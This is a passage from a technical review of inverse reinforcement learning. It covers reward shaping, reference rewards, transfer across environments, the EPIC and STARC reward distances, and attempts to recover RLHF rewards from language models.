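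Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that data on real reference payoffs, such as entry costs and scrap values, are extremely rare. An earlier study by Kalouptsidi used demolition prices to measure the scrap values of ships. These values varied dramatically between states of the shipping industry, so setting them to zero in every state would have described them poorly.

An analyst with other data can do better by basing the normalisation on measurements. If a hospital has records of patients' outcomes under its usual care, for instance, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests setting μ to the doctors' own policy and g(s) to the average outcome in each state. This still assumes that the doctors were trying to improve the recorded outcome.

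### Predictions that survive a wrong reference reward

A wrong reference reward does not affect the prediction if every equivalent reward leads to the same one. Suppose a government wants more firms in the first firm's market, and an analyst has wrongly set the scrap value to zero. The analyst's model is then the shaped reward, with an entry cost of 6 instead of 24. For simplicity, suppose the firm makes no mistakes after the policy changes.

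| Policy | Prediction from the true reward | Prediction from the analyst's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | Enters and stays | Enters and stays |
| Subsidy of 12 | Enters and leaves repeatedly | Enters and leaves repeatedly |
| Subsidy of half the entry cost | Enters and leaves repeatedly | Enters and stays |

With the subsidy of 12, the real firm pays 12 to enter and can sell its equipment a year later for 20, worth 18 today, so it gains 6 on each round trip. In the analyst's model, the firm receives 6 for entering and nothing for leaving, so it also gains 6. The half-price subsidy is still worth 12 to the real firm but only 3 in the analyst's model, where the firm loses 3 on each round trip. The analyst would therefore predict a stable market when firms would in fact constantly enter and leave.

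Adding a stated amount to both rewards leaves the difference between them unchanged, so it is still a shaping term. Halving one payoff in each reward changes that difference. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that only three kinds of change to the payoffs give reliable predictions whatever the transition probabilities:

- adding amounts fixed in advance, which may differ between states and actions
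- multiplying every payoff by the same number
- adding the same quantity to every payoff, even if it depends on the payoffs themselves.

Predictions about removing an action also don't depend on the choice of reference reward, as long as the remaining actions lead to the same states as before. Predictions about giving one group another group's payoffs do depend on it if only some actions' payoffs are replaced. If the payoffs for all actions are replaced, the prediction doesn't depend on the reference reward when both groups face the same transition probabilities.

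Changing the transition probabilities is usually unsafe. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a. If the reference rewards are wrong by a vector e, the inferred rewards for action a are wrong by

(I − γP_a)(I − γP_a₀)⁻¹e

A prediction for new transition probabilities or a new discount factor holds for every possible e only if this matrix is the same in the old and new environments for every action.

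Assumptions about the form of the payoff can make some of these predictions valid. Suppose the firm's payoff is a fixed cost plus a known measure of demand multiplied by an unknown coefficient. If demand varies enough, and the firm can't influence it, the firm's choices determine the coefficient but not the fixed costs. A wrong scrap value then doesn't affect predictions about more volatile demand. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that this result applies to most published predictions of this type, if the assumed form is correct.

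Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested a reference payoff against real data. Scott's model of American farmland had set some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero. They used resale prices to measure what the land was worth to its owners, and rejected those zeros. Their corrected model and the original predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns. But when the cost of replanting crops rose, as it would under a fertiliser tax, the two models predicted opposite responses. So a model that fits the choices perfectly and is right about one policy can still get the direction of another policy's effect wrong.

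A correct prediction of behaviour doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of how much better off the agent will be, which needs further conditions. Additive changes are safe for both. Gao warns especially about percentages, because they depend on where zero is. A day that warms from 1°C to 11°C is 1,000 per cent hotter in Celsius but less than 4 per cent hotter in kelvin.

*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that even additive changes can give unreliable predictions when several agents respond to each other. A subsidy to one firm changes that firm's behaviour, which for its rivals works like a change in the transition probabilities. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues address such problems by finding the range of outcomes consistent with the data, instead of assuming enough to get a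 single answer.

### Moving the reward to new dynamics

Researchers in IRL often want to learn a reward in one environment and use it in another, which these results show can fail. Shaping is harmless only under the transition probabilities used to construct it. Suppose one in five attempts to enter the market now fails, and the firm loses its entry cost when that happens. Under the true reward, an attempt is worth −24 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 30 = −2.4, where 30 is the value of staying in the market for ever, so the firm no longer enters. Under the shaped reward, it is worth −6 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.2, so a learner using that reward would keep trying.

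Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove how precisely an observer must know the reward to rule this out. Their theorem covers agents that receive a bonus, such as entropy, and may face limits on how they spend their time. The recovered rewards all give the same behaviour under every set of transition probabilities close to the original, and under every setting of the limits, if and only if each equals the true reward plus a constant. Even arbitrarily close to the original, there are two sets of transition probabilities such that rewards give the same behaviour under both only if they differ by a constant.

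If there is more than one state and the observer places no restriction on the reward, the data never meet this requirement, because shaping leaves one free number per state and the theorem allows only one in total. The requirement is met if the features satisfy the rank condition, or if the observer has a correct reference reward in every state and none of the limits is binding.

An incorrect reference reward also leaves a single candidate, so the candidates trivially agree in every environment. The theorem doesn't apply in this case, because it assumes that the true reward is among the candidates. Uniqueness is therefore poor evidence that a reward can be used in a new environment.

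However, the theorem requires success under every nearby set of transition probabilities. A much weaker requirement may be enough for one particular change, and readers can check that change with the matrix condition above.

Rewards that depend on the next state are even harder to transfer. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. Rewards of 0 for X and 10 for Y average 5, as do 100 for X and −90 for Y, so the agent behaves identically under both. If X becomes nine times as likely as Y, the averages become 1 and 81. Other pairs that average 5 in the old environment can average any number in the new one. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on transfer uses this freedom to show that if the transition probabilities change for every state and action, the old behaviour may give no information about which policies are optimal in the new environment. Assuming that the reward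 depends only on the state and action avoids this problem, though the ambiguity from shaping remains.

Adversarial IRL, a popular method, tries to learn the split between reward and shaping instead of fixing it in advance. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from the learner's, and builds the classifier's score from a reward term and a shaping term. Kang finds that this gives the right split and removes the shaping ambiguity only if the true reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and well covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum.

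### Watching the agent under two discount factors

More varied data can replace some of these assumptions. Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each agent's behaviour determines the reward up to shaping, but the possible shaping terms differ between the agents. If only constants are shaping terms for both, the two agents' behaviour together determines the reward up to an added constant.

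The firm shows how this works. With inactivity set to zero and a discount factor of 0.9, noisy choices reveal an apparent entry cost of 24 − 0.9 × 20 = 6. A second firm with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.5 has an apparent entry cost of 24 − 0.5 × 20 = 14. The analyst can therefore solve

- entry cost − 0.9 × scrap value = 6
- entry cost − 0.5 × scrap value = 14

which gives a scrap value of 20 and an entry cost of 24. The less patient firm cares less about resale, and this difference reveals what resale is worth. The apparent profits, 1 and −7, both imply a true profit of 3. If they had disagreed, no single reward could have explained both firms.

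Two discount factors are not always enough to identify the reward. If a shopkeeper's choices don't affect tomorrow's weather, a bonus for every sunny day counts as shaping under any discount factor, so we can't infer it from the data.

Even when the theorem applies, the answer may be very sensitive to errors. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.1 in one apparent entry cost changes the inferred scrap value by 0.25. With 0.9 and 0.88, the same error changes it by 5. The method also assumes that the analyst knows both discount factors and that the two agents have the same reward, which is a strong assumption about two people or two firms.

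A deadline can provide similar variation with a single agent, because the future matters less as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can then recover the reward up to a constant if the reward is the same at every step and the observer knows any extra reward given at the end. In a deterministic environment, it is enough that the agent can stay in its starting state, can reach every other state within d moves, and has at least d + 1 steps. The observer needs to see many runs, because the agent's policy changes from step to step.

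### Estimation errors in transfer

These theorems assume that the observer knows the agent's policy exactly. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study the case where data is limited and the analyst has already chosen a reference policy and its average rewards. The analyst has expert demonstrations from one environment, and records from a second that show how that environment behaves but contain no rewards.

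Hao and colleagues solve the equations for both environments together. Estimating the reward in the first environment and then planning with it in the second would carry any error in solving the first set of equations into the second problem as a false reward. Solving both sets together cancels the effect of this error to a first approximation, but not the effect of misjudging the first environment's transition probabilities.

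They tested both approaches on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations, using no treatment as the reference action. With 2,500 expert episodes, the joint method reduced the mean squared error in estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. Large errors in value often leave the ranking of treatments unchanged, though, and the resulting policy's shortfall from the best policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

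The experiment also revealed a weakness of reference actions. The method infers every reward from a contrast with no treatment, so an error in that baseline spreads to all the other rewards. A variant of the joint method estimated the values in the first environment about equally well on average, but was much less accurate for no treatment. Its mean squared error in the reward was 18.6, compared with 4.8 for the main version and 5.6 for the two-stage approach.

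## Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

The numerical difference between a recovered reward and the true one means little unless both follow the same normalisation. Dividing each reward by its norm is not enough to ensure this.

### What a unit norm leaves in

Suppose a cat lives in two rooms, one warm and one cold, and each day either stays where it is or changes rooms, with no final day. The first feature marks the warm room and the second marks the cold one, so every state has exactly one feature. One analyst reports the weights (1, 0) and another reports (10, 9). The second reward is 9 higher than the first in both rooms, so a warm day is worth 1 more than a cold one under either reward, and both imply the same behaviour.

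Dividing by the L1 norm turns the weights into (1, 0) and (10/19, 9/19). The difference in reward between the rooms is still 1 under the first weights but only 1/19 under the second. If γ = 1/2, the best policy returns 1 more than the worst under the first reward and 1/19 more under the second. A policy guaranteed to lose at most 0.05 could therefore lose 5 per cent of that difference under the first reward and 95 per cent under the second.

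Potential shaping causes the same problem. For the firm that enters and leaves a market, the true reward has an L1 norm of 47 and the shaped reward has an L1 norm of 7. Dividing each reward by its norm makes the firm appear to have nearly seven times as much at stake under the shaped reward, although both rewards imply the same choices.

Distances between normalised weights are also misleading. A cat with weights (9/19, 10/19) prefers the cold room, but its weights are an L1 distance of only 2/19 from (10/19, 9/19). The weights (1, 0) describe the same preferences as (10/19, 9/19) but are 18/19 away from them.

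### EPIC

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching how the policy behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this test can mislead, because training may go wrong even when the reward is right, and a policy trained on a wrong reward may behave well until circumstances change.

Gleave and colleagues instead compare the rewards themselves, using a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first replaces each reward with a standard version:

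C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, drawn independently from distributions that the analyst chooses. Shaping R with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. The second term loses γΦ(s′) and the third gains Φ(s), which cancels this addition. The remaining changes are averages of Φ, which cancel each other.

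For a reward that depends only on the current state, the formula reduces to γ times the difference between R(s′) and the average reward. With γ = 1/2, the cat gets 1/4 for ending up in the warm room and −1/4 for ending up in the cold one, whether its weights were (1, 0) or (10, 9).

The next table compares dividing by the norm immediately with removing the shaping and then dividing. In the last two columns, each pair gives the rewards for choosing the warm room and the cold room, in that order. Each number appears twice in the norm because the cat can make either choice from either room.

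| Weights | Divided by L1 norm | Shaping removed | Shaping removed, then divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1/4, −1/4) | (1/4, −1/4) |
| (10, 9) | (10/19, 9/19) | (1/4, −1/4) | (1/4, −1/4) |
| (10, 0) | (1, 0) | (5/2, −5/2) | (1/4, −1/4) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1/4, 1/4) | (−1/4, 1/4) |
| (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The last row is a degenerate reward with an L1 norm of 1. Removing the shaping reduces it to zero, so it can no longer be mistaken for a real preference.

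EPIC computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The correlation divides each reward by its standard deviation, which removes the effect of scale without a separate normalising step. The weights (1, 0) and (10, 9) are at distance 0, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at distance 1, the maximum.

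### STARC

*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison; Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards do so if and only if they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. EPIC removes differences due to shaping and positive scaling, but not those due to S′-redistribution.

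A STARC distance has three parts:

1. A linear function c maps each reward to a representative. The representative may differ from the original only by shaping and redistribution, and two rewards share one exactly when they differ only in these ways.
2. A norm n gives the standardised reward s(R) = c(R)/n(c(R)). If c(R) is zero, it stays zero.
3. A metric m measures the distance between s(R₁) and s(R₂). It can be any norm of their difference, or anything that stays within constant factors of a norm.

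One choice for c is value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. The analyst picks any policy π, computes its value V^π under R, and sets

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′)] − V^π(s)

where S′ is the state that follows a. The average of this reward under π is zero in every state. VAL is therefore the reference-policy rule used in inverse reinforcement learning, with the average set to zero. A false zero matters much less here than in predicting the effect of a subsidy, because the analyst applies the same rule to both rewards and then only compares them. With a cat that chooses at random as the reference, VAL gives 1/4 and −1/4, as EPIC did.

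Another choice for c is the equivalent reward with the smallest L2 norm, which is always unique. Skalse and Abate divide this reward by its L2 norm and take half the L2 distance between two such results, which gives a value between 0 and 1. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they describe 0.5 as the distance between roughly orthogonal rewards and say that almost all pairs are close to it. But two unit vectors at right angles are √2 apart, so half their distance is about 0.71. A value of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so rewards at that distance still partly agree.

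### Dividing by the gap between the best and worst policies

The analyst can also choose n to be the quantity that a unit norm was supposed to control:

n(R) = max J − min J

where J is a policy's expected return, and the maximum and minimum are over all policies. After division, the best policy always returns exactly 1 more than the worst.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this gap is a norm on rewards from which c has removed shaping and redistribution, because zero is the only such reward that gives every policy the same return. It is not a norm on all rewards, because a nonzero constant reward also has a gap of zero. Removing shaping and redistribution doesn't change the gap, because neither affects the difference in return between two policies.

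Even after the shaping is removed, the L1 norm only roughly determines the gap between a cat's best and worst policies. Suppose a second cat also has weights (1, 0) but loses 1/2 each time it changes rooms. VAL gives it a reward with an L1 norm of 1, the same as the first cat's. But if each cat is equally likely to start in either room, the gap is 1.25 for the second cat and 1 for the first.

### Distance and regret

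The point of a distance is to tell a user how much they could lose by optimising the wrong reward. Let J₁ and J₂ be the returns under R₁ and R₂. Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever J₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

The left side is the regret, the return lost under R₁ by moving from π₁ to a policy π₂ that does at least as well under R₂. Every STARC distance is sound, and the proof is short when the return gap serves as both n and m. Moving to π₂ does not lower the return under the standardised R₂, so any loss under the standardised R₁ must come from the difference between the two standardised rewards. A change of policy can lose at most the return gap of that difference, which is d. The regret is therefore at most d times the return gap of R₁, so U = 1.

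By this measure, the two cats are 0.8 apart, although going to the warm room and staying there is the best policy for both. The distance is large because they rank other policies differently. The second cat is indifferent between settling in the cold room and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of changing rooms every day and a 20 per cent chance of settling in the warm room. For the first cat, switching from the gamble to settling in the cold room loses 0.6 of the total gap, the worst case for this pair.

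STARC distances are also complete, meaning that for any two reward functions, some pair of policies produces a regret of at least a fixed multiple of the distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Skalse and colleagues prove that any two distances with both properties stay within constant factors of each other, and conclude that we should not expect substantial improvements on STARC. That conclusion depends on counting regret over all pairs of policies. A user who only wants the best policy for a fixed environment might prefer a less strict distance, under which the two cats would be identical.

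Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use a STARC distance to study what happens as optimisation moves a policy from its starting point towards the best one. The distance is the angle between two rewards after projection onto the directions in which policies can differ. They rescaled returns so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best 1, then optimised an imperfect reward with increasing pressure. In 19.3 per cent of experiments, the true return rose at first and later fell. The angle can help decide when to stop optimising. If the true reward lies within an angle θ of the imperfect one, a change in the policy's visits to states and actions is certain to increase the true return as long as it makes an angle of less than 90° − θ with the imperfect reward.

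### Where EPIC falls short

Gleave and colleagues prove a regret bound for EPIC too. If π_A and π_B are the best policies for R_A and R_B, then using π_B instead of π_A loses at most

16K × ‖R_A‖₂ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

under R_A, where K is larger when the coverage distribution neglects transitions that these policies make. The bound contains the norm of the original reward, with its constants and shaping still in place. That norm is about 13 times as large for (10, 9) as for (1, 0), so the bound is too, although the cat stands to lose the same amount. An analyst can fix this by subtracting the constant first.

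Redistribution is a more serious problem. Suppose that each day is sunny or wet with equal probability, whatever the cat does. One cat prefers the warm room and another the cold room, by 1 unit each, and both get 10 if the next day is sunny and −10 if it is wet. The weather doesn't affect which policies are better, so the two cats still rank all policies in opposite orders. But the weather dominates the correlation, and the EPIC distance between their rewards is about 0.025. A STARC distance averages over the weather and puts the two rewards at the maximum distance. More generally, the norm of a reward can be very large even when the gap between the best and worst policies is very small. Skalse and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment.

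EPIC is also incomplete. Suppose one action can lead to either of two states. One reward function gives 1 for reaching the first state and 0.01 for the second, another swaps these values, and both give zero for everything else. Both favour taking that action as often as possible, so they rank policies identically in every environment, but the EPIC distance between them is not zero.

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to work without knowing the transition probabilities, and their bound holds in environments the analyst has never seen. If the cats moved to a place where they could control the weather, they would agree about almost everything. The distance of 0.025 is reasonable when we don't know where a reward will be used, but very misleading when it will be used only in the first environment. Gleave and colleagues also observe that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every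 environment, because in some environments the agent's actions have no effect.

### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures of the distance between rewards on 49,152 pairs of rewards, in random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions. They measured how closely each distance correlated with the regret from optimising one reward in place of the other, as a share of the range of returns. Their full results show what each step contributes. All four figures in this table use the L1 norm for the final distance.

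| | Not divided by a norm | Divided by the L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.296 | 0.597 |
| After VAL | 0.149 | 0.873 |

Normalising alone helped, but much less than normalising after VAL. Removing shaping and redistribution without normalising did worse than doing neither, for reasons that aren't obvious.

With L2 norms throughout, EPIC scored 0.778 and VAL 0.856. DARD, an earlier method that accounts for the transition probabilities, scored 0.782. Part of EPIC's disadvantage comes from the norm, since its standard version, which uses L1 norms that weight each transition by its probability, scored 0.830. The highest score, 0.876, came from a version of VAL that removes shaping but not redistribution and uses a probability-weighted distance. The choice of norm also matters within the STARC family, where scores ranged from 0.707 to 0.873 even though the distances are equivalent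 up to constant factors.

These results depend on how the researchers generated the rewards. They gave every transition its own random reward, then rescaled 70 per cent of the rewards, shifted 30 per cent and shaped half. A method that removes such changes was bound to do well. The experiment shows that the method can remove them, but it does not measure how much shaping learned rewards usually contain.

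Gleave and colleagues tested rewards that algorithms had learned. In their task, a point had to travel around a wall to a goal, and the second maze had the wall in a different place. The distances below are between each learned reward and the true reward, with coverage from random exploration. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Return in training maze | Return in new maze |
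|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Adversarial IRL trains a policy together with the reward. Those policies did well in the training maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but a new policy trained on the same rewards failed badly even in that maze. The distance reveals this problem with the rewards, which evaluating only the original policies would miss.

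Gleave and colleagues designed the "Mirage" reward to make the method fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot, so the estimated distance is tiny, but a policy trained on the reward does very badly. The distance rose to 0.40 when they drew transitions from a mixture of expert and random behaviour, because a distance estimated from samples reflects only the transitions in the sample.

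STARC distances are also difficult to estimate in large environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues used a version whose maximum is 2. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance is zero. A reward with a second, less important target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the negative of the true reward 1.71. These estimates rank the rewards in the right order, but a user who saw only the 0.90 couldn't tell whether the learned reward was perfect or poor.

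### What the final division discards

Once the shaping has been removed, the size of a reward reflects how much is at stake, and the division removes that information. Two cats with weights (1, 0) and (10, 0) rank policies the same way, and the distance between their reward functions is zero, although the second cat has ten times as much to gain from the warm room.

Ignoring scale is right when the reward alone will decide between policies, because multiplying it by ten does not change those decisions. It is also sensible when the data do not determine the scale, as with an agent that never makes mistakes or one whose inverse temperature is unknown. A distance that depended on scale would then penalise a learned reward for the analyst's choice of unit.

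Ignoring scale is wrong when scale affects the prediction. For instance, if the inverse temperature is known, softmax behaviour depends on the size of the reward. With c = 1, the cat with weights (1, 0) chooses the warm room 62 per cent of the time, and the cat with weights (10, 0) chooses it 99 per cent of the time. The STARC distance between their reward functions is zero, so it does not reflect this difference.

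The division is also unsafe if someone will later add another term to the reward. The weights (1, 0) and (0.1, 0) are at distance zero. Suppose the new term is a penalty of 1/2 for each move. A cat in the cold room will move under the first weights, because it gains 1 before the penalty, but will stay under the second, because it gains only 0.1. The division is also unsafe for comparing the stakes of different agents, since it makes them all equal.

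Finally, dividing by a very small gap magnifies errors. Suppose the true weights are (5.001, 5) and an algorithm recovers (5, 5.001). The two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, so their distance is the largest possible, but with γ = 1/2, using the wrong one loses at most 0.001. If the reward has a meaningful unit, such as pounds, an analyst can avoid such false alarms by reporting the return gap alongside the distance.

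## Rewards recovered from language models

Language models are a useful test of inverse reinforcement learning because researchers can train one on a reward they know, then try to recover that reward from the text it writes. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the language model's output and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model has usually learned from people's choices between responses. An auditor who has only the finished language model cannot see the scores but may want to know what kinds of response scored highly.

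Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover the rewards of two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used RLHF to make each model less toxic, with an automatic toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then paired toxic text from before this training with non-toxic text from after it, and fitted a reward that scored the later text higher.

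### States, actions and demonstrations

In their formal description, the state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or parts of words) written so far, and the action is the next token. In practice, though, their reward scores finished text. Three later papers treat the whole exchange as a single step, with the prompt as the state and the full response as the action. They are *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) and *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026). All three use the trained model's responses as demonstrations and compare them with the original model's responses to the same prompts.

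| Paper | Form of the reward | How the researchers fit it | What sets the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Linear in the original model's internal features | Maximise the margin between paired texts | Bound on the L2 norm, minimum margin of 5 or 10 |
| Bou and colleagues | Linear in standardised internal features | Bayesian inference with softmax choice between two responses | Fixed temperature, Gaussian prior |
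| Patel and colleagues | Small neural network on text features | Margin or softmax, with extra weight on difficult pairs | Margin of 0.8 or temperature of 1 |
| Beigi and colleagues | Neural network with 98 million parameters | Pick out the trained model's response from among four of the original's | Temperature of 1 |

In every case the researchers choose the scale. Joselowitz and colleagues state the bound ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, as Abbeel and Ng did. Without it, their loss would not fix the scale. The loss is −x when the non-toxic text scores higher by x and 2x when the toxic text scores higher by x, so it doubles when the rewards double, as Ng and Russell's objective does.

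### What the two models' outputs determine

RLHF usually maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. If training reaches the optimum, the new probability of response o to prompt x is

π_E(o|x) = π₀(o|x) exp(R(x, o)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the original model and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

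R(x, o) = β log[π_E(o|x)/π₀(o|x)] + β log Z(x)

Suppose a model answered an angry message politely half the time before training and 88 per cent of the time afterwards. The polite answer's reward is then higher than the impolite answer's by β ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2β. The difference is 0.2 if β = 0.1 and 2 if β = 1, although the model's outputs are the same in both cases.

Beigi and colleagues prove that the comparisons identify the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Their proof omits β, which acts as the temperature, so an auditor who doesn't know β learns only R/β. Potential shaping reduces to adding this constant when there is only one step. Bou and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the response, so the constant can't differ between prompts.

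The recovered reward also explains only the change from the original model to the trained one. If both models refuse some request equally often, the reward for refusing equals the reward for complying, even if both almost always refuse. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds systematic value differences between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, and traces them to the log-probabilities of the pretrained models. An auditor who compares a trained model only with its original model would miss any value that the two share.

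*LC-ERD* (2026) calculates a reward for each token without a comparison model, by treating a language model's logits, the raw scores it gives each possible next token, as action values. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that this kind of derivation assumes near-optimal demonstrations. Each token's reward also cannot be identified from the model's outputs alone. Adding the same number to every logit at one point in a text changes no probability, but it moves reward between that token and the one before, which is potential shaping.

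### Does accurate prediction mean the reward is right?

The recovered rewards predict labels fairly well. Joselowitz and colleagues report accuracies of 84 per cent for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one in classifying sentences as toxic or non-toxic. In their error analysis, however, the smaller model's reward correctly classified 99.2 per cent of the non-toxic sentences in the test set but only half of the toxic ones, which implies an accuracy of about 75 per cent, below the reported 84 per cent.

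Bou and colleagues correctly predicted which of two responses came from the detoxified model 75 per cent of the time for Llama-3.2-1B and 77 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. When they trained for helpfulness instead, accuracy was about 73 per cent for both models. Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on five known reward models in turn. The rewards they recovered agreed with the true ones on 84 to 88 per cent of pairs.

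Patel and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether such agreement is enough, because they also measured the distance to the true reward. They subtracted the mean from each set of scores, divided by the L1 norm and took the L1 distance, which can be at most 2. "Failures" in this table are pairs that the reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The researchers identified them from either true toxicity labels or the reward's margins. F1 and AUC measure how well the reward classifies text, and higher is better.

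| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance to true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard max-margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Standard maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from margins | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The best classifier was further from the true reward than either standard method. (According to the paper's text, the margin-based version had the smallest distance, but the paper's table contradicts this.) Accurate prediction therefore shows that a reward roughly explains the data, but not that it is the true reward. The distances also need some caution, because subtracting one mean from all the scores does not remove constants that differ between prompts, so two rewards can be far apart by this measure and still rank the responses to every prompt identically.

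Patel and colleagues also offer a proof that emphasising failures reduces ambiguity. They require a larger margin on the difficult pairs, which excludes some weights that were previously allowed. But if the ordinary margin is M and the larger one is M′, multiplying any previously allowed weights by M′/M satisfies both requirements. Every direction therefore remains possible, and the larger margin excludes only smaller versions of the same preferences. It would exclude directions if the norm of the weights were fixed. The extra emphasis can still change which reward the algorithm finds, and it raised accuracy on 10,000 new human-written comments from 77.0 to 82.5 per cent.

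### How much the recovered rewards vary

Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these rewards had an F1 above 0.80 but gave very different scores to the same text. Some gave large negative scores to toxic sentences, while others gave large positive scores to non-toxic ones. The researchers call this non-identifiability a strength because each reward could reflect a different human preference. They suggest that a user could choose among them.

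That reading goes too far, because scores of −10 for toxic text and 0 for non-toxic text imply the same choices as scores of 0 and 10. "Penalises toxicity" and "rewards politeness" can therefore describe the same preference. Another suggestion is to bound the range of the rewards. This would limit the differences in size, but two rewards with the same range can still disagree about which of two polite answers is better.

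Bou and colleagues kept a distribution over rewards and measured ambiguity as the sum of the log variances of all the weights. They split the data into five rounds and used the result of each round as the prior for the next. The sum fell to −897, compared with −196 for a single round, although accuracy was slightly lower, at 75.2 per cent instead of 76.0. They concluded that sequential updating makes the reward more identifiable.

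Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrive in one batch or five. If both versions used the same data, the difference must come from the approximation, which ran for another 3,000 optimisation steps in each round. If the single round used less data, the fall shows only that more data helps.

The approximation can also hide ambiguity, because it treats the weights as independent. For the walker whose parks always have birdsong, suppose the weights on parks and birdsong each have a prior variance of 1, and the data determine their sum with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true variance of each weight is still about 0.5, because the data don't determine how the sum is split. The best approximation with independent weights gives each a variance of 0.01. Internal features of language models are often correlated, so a small variance from this approximation is weak evidence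 that the weights are identified.

The measure also depends on scale. Making the assumed inverse temperature ten times larger and the prior's standard deviation ten times smaller would shrink every weight tenfold and lower the total by 4.6 per weight, without any new information.

Their uncertainty estimates are more useful for flagging unfamiliar text. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the reward distinguished the affected outputs with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity classifier. They report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and distance from the training data. With a linear reward and standardised features, however, the variance is a weighted sum of squared distances from the average text, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed.

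### Retraining on the recovered reward

Retraining is a harder test than prediction, because the learner searches for high-scoring responses, which may be very different from those in the original pairs. Joselowitz and colleagues retrained their models over 15 random seeds. The smaller model's probability of toxic output fell from 12.4 per cent to 6.7 per cent with the true reward and 6.2 per cent with the recovered one. The larger model's fell from 23.7 per cent to 22.2 per cent with the true reward and 22.3 per cent with the recovered one, so the recovered reward matched only a very small improvement. When the original RLHF had gone badly, retraining the smaller model on the recovered reward raised toxicity to 16.5 per cent.

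Patel and colleagues reached toxicity rates of about 6 per cent with their method, 9 per cent with standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4 per cent with the true reward. Beigi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between responses from the original trained model and from a retrained one. The retrained model won 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean the two were equally good. Beigi and colleagues say they need only a reward that faithfully explains the change in behaviour, not the exact training reward, and these results support that more modest aim.

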